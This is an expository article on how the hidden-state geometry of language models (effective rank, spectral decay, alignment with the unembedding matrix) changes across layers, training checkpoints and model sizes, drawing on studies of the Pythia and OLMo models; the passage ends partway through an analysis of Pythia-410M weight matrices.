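# How the geometry of next-token prediction in language models changes with layer, training time and model size

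## What is measured: hidden states, the output matrix and the loss

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. To turn text into probabilities, the model computes vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The geometry of next-token prediction is how many directions these points spread over, which directions those are, and how the points are positioned relative to the matrix that converts the last vector into a prediction.

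Developers usually track training by the loss, a single number that falls as predictions improve. The loss does not show how the network arrives at those predictions, and the vectors in two networks with the same loss may be arranged quite differently.

### From a context to a loss

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example context "She poured the milk into the", which could plausibly continue with "cup" or "glass". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The embedding is the first term of a running sum that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer computes a vector from the sum and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.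 Its value at one position after a given layer is that layer's hidden state.

A layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then processes each position separately. In the example, the stream at the last position begins as the embedding of "the" and contains nothing about milk. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer without any layers could at best reproduce how often each token follows another, so it would predict whatever most often comes after "the". The information that favours "cup" over "end" or "world" has to reach the last position through attention.

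The layers read from the stream and write to it by linear maps. If we ignore the normalisation steps, as Elhage and colleagues do, we could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same predictions. The architecture doesn't give individual coordinates any meaning, so most measures in this field are quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as lengths, angles and variances. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that in wide models the embedding and the output matrix mostly use a small fraction of the available dimensions. Layers can use the rest to pass information to one another, so a hidden state can contain a lot of information that doesn't directly affect the prediction of the next token.

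After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state. Call the result h. The unembedding W_U is a matrix with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and d columns; in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model it has 50,304 rows and 2,048 columns. Multiplying gives one score, or logit, per token:

z = W_U h, so that z_t = w_t · h,

where w_t is the row for token t. A token scores high when h points along its row. The softmax then turns scores into probabilities, p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits count.

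Suppose the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, "glass" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.2. If the next token is "cup", the surprisal is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If it is "glass", the surprisal is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. The next-token loss is the average surprisal over many positions. It never reaches zero on real text, because a context like this one can continue with either word.

### How the loss acts on the last hidden state

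Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each quantity and moves the weights a little way downhill. For a single position whose true next token is y, the loss in terms of the logits is

L = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j).

Differentiating with respect to z_j gives p_j, minus 1 if j is the true token. Collected into a vector this is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in place y and zeros elsewhere. Since z = W_U h, the chain rule gives the gradient at the unembedding's input:

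∇_h L = W_Uᵀ(p − e_y) = Σ_j p_j w_j − w_y.

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) starts its analysis of training from this expression, and *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weighted sum. The gradient is the average of all token rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the row of the actual next token. A step downhill pushes h towards that token's row and away from the rows of the tokens to which the model gave high probability. If the next token in the milk example is "glass", the push is 0.7 times the row for "glass", minus 0.5 times the row for "cup", minus the rows of all other tokens weighted by their probabilities, which total 0.2. Over many occurrences of the context, these pushes cancel once the probabilities match the actual frequencies.

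Training also moves the rows of W_U. The gradient for W_U is (p − e_y)hᵀ, so a gradient step moves the true token's row towards h and every other row away from h in proportion to that token's probability. The hidden states and the output matrix therefore shape each other throughout training. The loss gradient reaches earlier layers only after the later layers have transformed it, and how much of the output matrix's geometry it retains has to be measured.

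W_U is also a bottleneck, because it maps the d entries of h to V logits, and d is usually far smaller than V. The logits for all contexts together therefore form a matrix of rank at most d. In backpropagation, W_Uᵀ maps the logit gradient p − e_y from V entries to d, which removes any part of it perpendicular to the columns of W_U. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the removed part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. It had 95–99% of the norm of the full logit gradient, somewhat less in wider models, and this share barely changed over the training of OLMo-2 1B. Because perpendicular lengths combine by their squares, the remaining part still has 14–31% of the original norm, rather than 1–5%. This agrees with the cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between the full gradient and the remaining part.

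Linear algebra guarantees that the gradient is compressed, but researchers disagree about whether this harms training. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same layers but output matrices of different rank. The full-rank model (rank 4,096) needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a low-rank output matrix also restricts which predictions the model can make. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving only the rank of the gradient passed back to the layers raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output matrix raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the layers still trains W_U. When Murugan removed that part from the W_U update in a small byte-level model, the loss rose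 from 2.26 to 2.89. Models this small cannot settle what happens at 2 billion parameters, but Murugan's rank experiment separates the effect of compressing the gradient from the effect of restricting predictions, which Godey and Artzi's experiment did not.

### The shape of a cloud of hidden states

One hidden state is a point; the hidden states of many contexts form a cloud. To describe its shape, take M contexts, record the hidden state at the last token of each, subtract the mean, and stack the results as rows of a matrix F. The covariance matrix is

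Σ = FᵀF / M,

with d rows and d columns. For any direction v of length 1, the number vᵀΣv is the variance of the cloud along v. A cloud shaped like a cigar has a large variance along one axis and small ones across it. The eigenvectors of Σ are the axes of the cigar (or of its d-dimensional counterpart), and the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are the variances along them. The ordered list is the spectrum. Li and colleagues, for example, compute it from 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, using the last layer's state at the last token.

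How many directions does such a cloud use? Strictly, nearly always all of them, since few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a count that takes sizes into account. Turn the eigenvalues into shares of the total, s_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i).

With four directions and shares of 0.25 each, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.59 and the effective rank is about 1.8, although the ordinary rank is still 4. The effective rank ranges from 1, when the cloud lies along a single line, up to the ordinary rank.

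Two versions of this number are called RankMe. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced it for image models in *RankMe*, and normalised the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Li and colleagues normalise the eigenvalues themselves. The second four-direction cloud above has an effective rank of 1.8 by the eigenvalue version and about 3.1 by the singular-value version, so figures from papers that use different versions can't be compared directly. Garrido and colleagues also advise using the number only to compare runs of one training method. In their image models, a high value was necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

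The spectral decay exponent α summarises the same spectrum by its slope. In many networks the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) compute the covariance matrix over an evaluation set and estimate α by fitting this line to its eigenvalues. A larger exponent means that fewer directions dominate. With α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. If a cloud of width 1,024 followed the law exactly, its effective rank would be about 182 for α = 1 and about 5 for α = 2. Real spectra bend, so the exponent and the effective rank need not match this precisely, and the fitted slope can depend on which part of the spectrum is used. Ghosh and colleagues also do not subtract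 the mean before computing the covariance, so a cloud far from the origin has one very large eigenvalue that reflects its mean.

### The directions that the unembedding reads

The spectrum of the hidden states gives no information about the output matrix. For that one needs the singular value decomposition of W_U, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

W_U = Σ_i σ_i a_i v_iᵀ, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0.

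The right-singular vectors v_i are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and each a_i is a pattern over the vocabulary. A step of length 1 along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i. The matrix therefore maps a ball of hidden states to an ellipsoid in logit space, stretched most along a_1, a_2 and the next few. The unembedding subspace is the span of the k leading right-singular vectors, and Ruscio and Thompson usually take k = 50.

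Xu first folds the weights of the final normalisation into the output matrix and removes the component that shifts all logits together. Without the second step, a leading singular direction can raise every logit by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax probabilities.

To compare two k-dimensional subspaces, take a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning each, as the columns of matrices A and B. Their overlap is

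‖AᵀB‖² / k,

the sum of the squares of all entries of AᵀB, divided by k. For two lines this is the squared cosine of the angle between them; in general it is the mean squared cosine of the k angles that relate the subspaces. Identical subspaces have overlap 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Random ones have k/d on average, because a random unit vector spreads its squared length evenly over d perpendicular directions and k of these lie in any given subspace. For k = 50 the baseline is 50/1,024, about 0.049, in Pythia-410M, and about 0.024 in OLMo-2-1B, whose width is 2,048. An overlap of 0.1 is thus about twice chance in one model and four times chance in the other.

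### What "geometry for prediction" can mean

Papers in this area use similar words for three different questions. One is how many directions the hidden states spread across, which effective rank and the decay exponent measure. Neither measure depends on the output matrix W_U, so rotating the hidden states without changing W_U would leave both values the same but ruin the predictions.

Subspace overlap measures whether the directions in use are those that the unembedding amplifies. Variance can be concentrated in a few directions that are not aligned with the unembedding. Ruscio and Thompson examined the gradients at the layers' outputs in Pythia-410M during continued training on ordinary text. Fifty of 1,024 directions held 57% of the gradients' variance, but their overlap with the unembedding subspace was only 0.076, not far above the 0.049 expected by chance.

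Moving a hidden state along different directions can change the logits by the same amount but the prediction by very different amounts. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by a small ε and lowering the other by ε shifts the prediction. The same change to two tokens with almost no probability moves the logits just as far but leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Xu therefore measures the change in the predicted distribution separately from the distance in logit space. A direction can be prominent in the cloud of hidden states, or strongly amplified by W_U, and still have little effect on the choice between plausible tokens.

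### Pythia, OLMo and the value of saved checkpoints

Studying how a model's geometry develops requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Until 2023, most work of this kind used models or checkpoints that outsiders could not obtain. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a suite of models made for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Every run on a given version used the same data order, with 2,097,152 tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens in all. At any given step, models of different sizes trained on the same version have therefore processed the same text.

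Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The input embedding and unembedding are separate matrices, so the unembedding can develop separately from the input embedding.

| Model | Layers | Width d | Parameters without embeddings | Chance overlap for k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 19 million | 0.098 |
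| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 0.065 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 0.049 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 0.024 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.5 billion | 0.020 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 0.012 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion | 0.010 |

Width and depth do not always increase with parameter count in the Pythia models. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has eight fewer layers. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same depth. Comparing such pairs helps separate the effects of width and depth, but only imperfectly, because the learning rate also changes with size, from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest.

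OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the other model family that recurs in this literature. *OLMo* (2024) came with 1B and 7B models, more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, and tools for looking up the training data used at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed with 7B, 13B and 32B models, their full training data and thousands of checkpoints; there is also a 1B version. These runs are much longer than Pythia's, at about 4 trillion tokens for the 1B and 7B models that Li and colleagues studied. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo-2, the newer OLMo-3 7B, two 7B models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia, excluding Pythia models below 410M because they performed poorly. A result found in both Pythia and OLMo is more convincing than one found in only one of them, since the two families differ in data, architecture and length of training.

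### Better between checkpoints, between models or between texts

"The geometry changes when the loss improves" can describe three different comparisons. The most common follows one model through its checkpoints. The loss falls almost without interruption during training, but the geometry can reverse direction, as Li and colleagues found in both model families. Even when the loss and the geometry correlate across checkpoints, this is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate.

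Comparisons between models fix the training step and vary the size. Larger models have a lower loss, but they are also wider, and the maximum possible effective rank rises with width, from 512 in Pythia-70M to 5,120 in Pythia-12B. A higher effective rank in a larger model may therefore reflect only its greater width. The decay exponent does not depend on width in this way, and an overlap can be compared with the value of k/d for that model's width.

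One can also fix the weights and compare texts, since a model predicts some better than others. Xu replaced the component of the final hidden state along the least amplified directions with its average. This raised the loss several times as much as random changes of the same length did, but a tenth of the texts accounted for most of that excess. Averages over texts can hide such differences completely. Measures of shape also need care when applied to a single text, because a covariance matrix describes a collection of points and a text supplies only one point per token. A 200-token passage therefore has an effective rank below 200, however wide the model is.

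A property can rise during training in every model, be lower in large models than in small ones, and be unrelated to how a given model's loss varies between texts. These findings would be consistent because they compare losses across training steps, model sizes and texts respectively.

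## Expansion and contraction of the final layer during training

While a language model trains, its loss falls almost continuously, but the effective rank of its final hidden states falls, then rises, then falls again. Li and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia and OLMo-2 and compared its turning points with changes in what the models could do. Other researchers have since found mostly the same order of events. It is much less clear how these changes in geometry relate to better prediction.

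### What Li and colleagues measured

The 15,000 texts come from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages that differs from Pythia's training data. Each text supplies one point, its final hidden state, so the cloud shows how final states differ between texts but not how hidden states vary within a text.

The main analysis covers the five Pythia models from 1B to 12B and the 1B and 7B models of OLMo-2. The OLMo-2 training runs are about thirteen times as long as Pythia's, so slow changes have more time to develop.

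Estimating the shape of a cloud in thousands of dimensions takes many points. Pythia-12B has a width of 5,120, so there are about three texts per dimension. Li and colleagues estimate that roughly 10,000 samples are needed. They repeated the measurement on OLMo-2 1B with different numbers of texts and different text lengths, and on both model families with other text collections. The phases occurred in the same order each time.

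### Collapse at the start of training

Li and colleagues divide training into phases that they name "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". Plainer names are collapse, expansion and contraction.

An untrained model has random weights, and its final hidden states spread over many directions. Early in training, most of the variance moves into a few directions, so the effective rank drops and the spectral decay exponent rises. Li and colleagues place this collapse in the learning-rate warm-up, the period at the start of training when the size of the weight updates climbs to its peak. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that warm-up lasts for the first 1% of steps in Pythia (1,430 steps, or 3 billion tokens) and the first 2,000 steps in OLMo-2 (about 8.5 billion tokens for the 7B model).

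The collapse in Pythia is much shorter than the learning-rate warm-up. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured the effective rank of the final layer in the 160M, 410M and 2.8B models, using ordinary text from the Pile and six sets of short test prompts, such as simple sums and questions about capital cities. Billa used the singular-value version of RankMe, so the values are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, but the timing is still informative. On all seven sets and in all three models, the effective rank fell by 50–90% from step 0 and reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256, after only 67 to 537 million tokens. The cloud therefore began to expand again while the learning rate was still rising.

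The minimum hardly depended on the model's width. On six of the seven sets, the 2.8B model's minimum (width 2,560) differed by 4–22% from the 160M model's (width 768).

The collapse also seems to require random starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two versions of a 28-layer model trained on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of a trained language model. The random version collapsed and then expanded. The other version's effective rank on time series decreased only moderately, and that version appears to have skipped the initial collapse. It is probably the random initial arrangement that collapses, though a rising learning rate may affect how fast this happens.

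Li and colleagues connect this phase with repetitive output. They gave OLMo-2 7B a sentence about a lone ship sailing towards the horizon. At step 1,000, halfway through the warm-up, the model described the sky as "dark, dark, dark" and repeated the word until the sample ended. At step 920,000 it described a small two-masted vessel, but still repeated that it was a pirate ship. Repetition is common in barely trained models, so these samples don't show that the narrow cloud caused it.

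### Expansion, contraction and possible further cycles

In Li and colleagues' models, the effective rank grows two- to threefold after the collapse, and the decay exponent falls. The effective rank can still end below its initial value. For example, a model that loses 80% of its effective rank and then triples what remains ends at 60% of the starting value. Billa also describes the recovery as partial.

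Then the effective rank declines and the exponent rises again. In Pythia-2.8B, Billa found that the effective rank on Pile text fell from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000 (roughly 210 to 300 billion tokens). This 7% drop is small compared with the initial collapse.

The start of the decline also depends on the text. When Billa used prompts about working out the order of several objects from clues, the effective rank in the same model reached its minimum of 7.8 at step 32, recovered by step 1,000 and declined gradually for the rest of training. The step at which expansion turns to contraction is therefore specific to a model and a set of texts.

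Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, obtained the same sequence with a different measure. They computed the covariance of the hidden states within each of 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports), and from it the participation ratio, 1 / Σ_i s_i² for variance shares s_i. Like the effective rank, the participation ratio equals 4 for four equal shares, but it gives more weight to the largest shares. For example, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a participation ratio of about 1.4 and an effective rank of about 1.8.

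Song and colleagues recorded the typical value in the second half of the layers, excluding the last, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. It dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training, ending at about 27 out of 2,048 dimensions. Between steps 256 and 512, soon after Billa's minimum, the hidden states in these layers also moved abruptly into the range typical of trained models. Pythia has no checkpoints between those two steps, so the timing cannot be narrowed further.

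Li and colleagues describe the contraction as preserving variance along the dominant directions while it shrinks along the others. Their two measures, effective rank and the decay exponent, cannot establish this because both depend only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. For example, a cloud with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along its axes has an effective rank of about 3.4. The effective rank falls to about 2.7 if the first variance doubles to 8, and also if the first stays at 4 and the others halve. The decay exponent is also the same in both cases. A model could therefore contract by adding variance to its dominant directions without losing any elsewhere. Distinguishing the two cases requires the eigenvalues themselves and, for a fair comparison between checkpoints, the scale of the hidden states.

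More phases may follow the contraction. Li and colleagues note that the effective rank of OLMo-2 7B seems to go through further expansion and contraction late in training. When they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, those with more pretraining had a higher effective rank. Pythia's shorter runs may end during the first contraction.

### Other layers and models below 1B

Li and colleagues also computed both measures in intermediate layers and report the same three phases throughout the network. They use this to justify tracking only the last layer. Song and colleagues' result comes from layers before the last, so it supports them on the order of events.

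The layers do not change in step, however. *Logic Before Language* (2026) followed three groups of layers through about 109 billion tokens of language training. The expansion and contraction were recognisable in all three, but their timing and size differed. The differences can be larger in small models. Billa trained transformers on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic and found that the collapse was deepest near the output. In an eight-layer model trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank at the low point was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. Once the model could do the task, the middle layers spread out again but the last stayed narrow, so measuring only the last layer would have missed the change in the middle ones.

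For models below 1B parameters, the evidence is good for the first two phases and weaker for the third. Li and colleagues restrict their claim of stable trends to models of 1B and above in the preprint, but not in the published version. In both versions, they include curves for smaller Pythia models in an appendix and state that the phases persist from 160M upwards, which leaves out Pythia-70M. Billa's measurements confirm the collapse and partial recovery at 160M and 410M. Billa reports a late decline at 410M on the ordering prompts, but only at 2.8B on ordinary text.

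### Agreement with short phrases and accuracy on questions

These turning points are not visible in the loss, so Li and colleagues looked for changes in the kind of information that the Pythia models from 1B to 12B use.

Each model was compared with an infinity-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting phrases in the training data. Given "She poured the milk into the", the infinity-gram model searches the data for the whole string. If the string never occurs, it drops the first token and searches again, until it finds a match. It then counts what comes next. If the first match is "milk into the" and "cup" follows in 10 of its 40 occurrences, "cup" gets a probability of 0.25.

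For this comparison Li and colleagues used TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions. For each correct answer, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens under the language model and under the infinity-gram model, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of products. The correlation is high when the two models tend to give high probability to the same answers. The infinity-gram model used very little context here, since the longest matching string had at most four tokens in 72% of cases and at most five in 89%.

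Li and colleagues measured how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies of short phrases in its training data. They call this correlation distributional memorization, though it doesn't test whether the model can recite passages from that data. The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly. It can level off or fall without the model forgetting the phrase frequencies, if the model learns to use information that the phrase counts ignore.

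Accuracy on TriviaQA, without worked examples in the prompt, rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off, and most of the gain came during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved more steadily through the expansion and the contraction. Li and colleagues say this is because a model needs to combine information from the whole question for TriviaQA, which it learns to do mainly during the contraction, but can answer many SciQ questions with shorter associations.

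Part of this contrast could come from how the two tests are scored. Guessing gets 25% on SciQ, and a small shift in probability can change which of the four options ranks first. On TriviaQA the model has to produce the answer. If the probability of each token in a three-token answer rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.027 to 0.216, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden gain. Billa observed a similar effect in small models, where the log-probability of correct answers passed the midpoint of its rise 3–15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Li and colleagues also measured agreement with phrase counts on TriviaQA itself. Learning answers that can't be predicted from short phrases raises a model's accuracy and may also stop its agreement with the counts from rising, even if the geometry plays no part.

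Li and colleagues also report correlations between SciQ accuracy and the shape of the cloud. Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model, accuracy correlated at 0.67 to 0.84 with the decay exponent and at −0.64 to −0.89 with the effective rank. For OLMo-2 1B, the correlations were 0.54 and −0.62. Accuracy thus tended to be higher when the cloud was narrower, but during the expansion it improved while the effective rank rose. The relation therefore has opposite signs in the two phases, and the correlation over a whole run depends on how many checkpoints fall in each. The reported p-values correspond to about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model and assume that the checkpoints are independent, although successive checkpoints of one run are not.

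### Removing the dominant directions

If the contraction packed useful information into the dominant directions, removing those directions should make the model perform worse. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ by removing the 10 or 50 directions with the largest variance from the hidden states. In a second test, they kept only those directions. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
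|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top 10 directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and Pythia-1B's accuracy rose slightly. With only those 10 directions kept, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and with 50 kept, they scored just above it.

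So a direction can account for much of the difference between texts but matter very little for choosing the right answer. One possible reason is that the SciQ score depends only on which of the four options is most probable. For example, a dominant direction might separate formal from informal text and shift the scores of all four options by similar amounts, so removing it would leave their order unchanged.

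On their project page, Li and colleagues conclude that the "spectral tail" contains critical information for the task. Their published paper concludes more cautiously that information is spread over the full spectrum. The experiment better supports the paper's conclusion, because removing the top 50 directions in Pythia-1B leaves 1,998 others, including many with moderate variance, and Li and colleagues do not report removing only the smallest. The two halves of the test also delete very different numbers of directions, since keeping only the top 10 in Pythia-1B means deleting 2,038. Keeping 10 random directions might work just as badly. Testing this would show whether the dominant directions contain unusually little information about the answer or whether any 10 directions would be too few.

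The result also makes it harder to explain the better answers by the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ improves as variance becomes more concentrated, but the most dominant directions are not needed for SciQ in the trained models. The improvement could come from directions with less variance, or from a better arrangement of the hidden states that develops alongside the concentration. Neither the effective rank nor the decay exponent can distinguish these possibilities.

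### Training after pretraining

The cloud's shape keeps changing when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8B model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its effective rank rose during training on example answers and again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cloud then narrowed during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. The model's range of solutions narrowed too. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

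### What coincidence in time can show

Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. In a single training run, anything a model learns early will tend to coincide with the expansion, and anything it learns late with the contraction. The measurements do show that prediction can improve while hidden states spread over fewer directions.

The same coincidence appears in five Pythia models, but they are not fully independent tests because they share their data order and, apart from the peak value, their learning-rate schedule. Either could set the timing of both the geometry and the TriviaQA gains in all five. OLMo-2 has a different data order and schedule, but the comparison with phrase counts and TriviaQA covers only Pythia. The possible extra cycles in OLMo-2 7B would provide a sharper test. If contraction causes the gains on long questions, those gains should slow whenever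 the cloud expands again.

Billa instead argues from the order of events, since in hard tasks the collapse and recovery come before the ability appears. Pythia-2.8B solved none of the ordering problems through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end, long after the effective rank had recovered. But the collapse comes at the start of every run, so it precedes everything a model learns later. Pythia-410M went through the same collapse and recovery on these prompts, with a minimum effective rank of 6.8, and never learned the task reliably. Its accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. The collapse and recovery may be necessary for learning the task, but they don't predict whether a model will succeed.

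Stronger evidence would come from changing the geometry and seeing how that affects what the model learns. Billa froze one layer of a two-layer model during the first 1,000 steps. In one run, freezing the last layer delayed the learning of three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the first layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another random seed, both delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable evidence about causes. *Logic Before Language* altered the contraction more successfully, by training a model on formal logical derivations before any ordinary text. In the middle and later stages of language training, this model had a much lower effective rank than one trained without the derivations. But the derivations may also have taught it useful skills directly, so any difference in performance could come from those skills.

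Li and colleagues can reproduce expansion and contraction in a toy model with unequal token frequencies and few dimensions, which makes a common origin in the training objective plausible. But a particular effective rank doesn't guarantee a particular loss. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured the effective rank of the unembedding and found many poorly performing models with a high value. The shape of the cloud also doesn't show whether its directions suit the unembedding. Xu finds that this depends on model size, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*.

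## When the weights turn towards the output directions

A final hidden state is the sum of the token embedding and everything the layers add to the residual stream, so its direction depends on the matrices that produce those additions. Ruscio and Thompson tracked these matrices through the training of Pythia-410M and compared them with the unembedding subspace, which is spanned by the 50 directions that the output matrix amplifies most. The matrices turned towards this subspace within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Over the rest of training, the share of their weights in the subspace fell by about half.

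### How a write matrix gets its directions

Each layer has two matrices whose output goes directly into the residual stream: the attention output matrix W_O, which combines what the attention heads have collected from earlier positions, and W_2, the second matrix of the MLP. Ruscio and Thompson call both writes. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, are reads because they take the stream as input. They determine how much a head attends to each earlier position.

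At position t, a write matrix W turns an input x_t into an output y_t = W x_t, which the layer adds to the stream. Let δ_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t, the direction in which a small change of the output would raise the loss fastest. Ruscio and Thompson call it the upstream gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for the matrix is

∇_W L = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ.

In each term, every column is a multiple of δ_t, so the columns of the full gradient are sums of the upstream gradients weighted by the inputs x_t. If all the upstream gradients in a batch pointed along one direction u, a plain gradient step could change the layer's output only along u. For W_Q and W_K, the stream vector is x_t rather than δ_t, so the directions that are prominent in the hidden states are also prominent in their gradients.

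The actual change in the weights can differ from this. Contributions from two positions with the same input and opposite upstream gradients cancel out. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, also rescales the step for each weight separately, which can move the update out of the span of the upstream gradients. Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat the upstream gradients as candidate directions and measure how much training uses each of them.

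Do upstream gradients point into the unembedding subspace? In terms of the unembedding's singular value decomposition, the gradient at its input, W_Uᵀ(p − e_y), is

Σ_i σ_i (a_i · (p − e_y)) v_i.

The gradient's component along v_i is large if the unembedding amplifies v_i strongly and the prediction error p − e_y resembles the vocabulary pattern a_i. The factor σ_i gives the leading directions more weight, but the errors may overlap little with the leading patterns. Later layers also transform the gradient as it propagates back to an earlier layer. So training on next-token loss doesn't guarantee that write matrices will turn towards the unembedding subspace.

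### The relative subspace fraction

Let Π be the projection onto the unembedding subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. For a write matrix M, Ruscio and Thompson define the relative subspace fraction as

RSF = (‖ΠM‖² / ‖M‖²) / (k/d),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies in the subspace. The denominator is the share that a randomly oriented matrix would have on average, so a value of 1 means no preference for the subspace.

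In Pythia-410M, k/d is 50/1,024, or 0.0488. Suppose the squared entries of W_2 add up to 1,000 and those of ΠW_2 add up to 123. The share is then 0.123, and the RSF is 0.123/0.0488 = 2.52. Doubling every weight would quadruple both sums and leave the RSF unchanged, so the RSF depends on the orientation of the weights but not their size. It would reach its maximum of 20.5 if W_2 wrote only into the subspace.

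### Pythia-410M step by step

The table gives the average RSF of W_O and W_2 over all layers, comparing each checkpoint's weights with its own unembedding. The gradient overlap is between the 50 main directions of the upstream gradients and the unembedding subspace, and its chance level is 0.049.

| Step | Training tokens | Gradient overlap | RSF of write matrices | Share in the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
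| 16 | 34 million | – | 1.00 | 4.9% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.053 | – | – |
| 256 | 537 million | 0.078 | 1.05 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.242 | 2.52 | 12.3% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | – | 2.08 | 10.2% |
| 16,000 | 34 billion | – | 1.59 | 7.8% |
| 64,000 | 134 billion | – | 1.38 | 6.7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | – | 1.30 | 6.3% |

At step 64 the gradients barely favour the subspace. This is unsurprising, because the unembedding is still close to its random starting values. A random matrix with 50,304 rows and 1,024 columns amplifies its strongest direction only about a third more than its weakest, so its 50 leading directions are nearly arbitrary.

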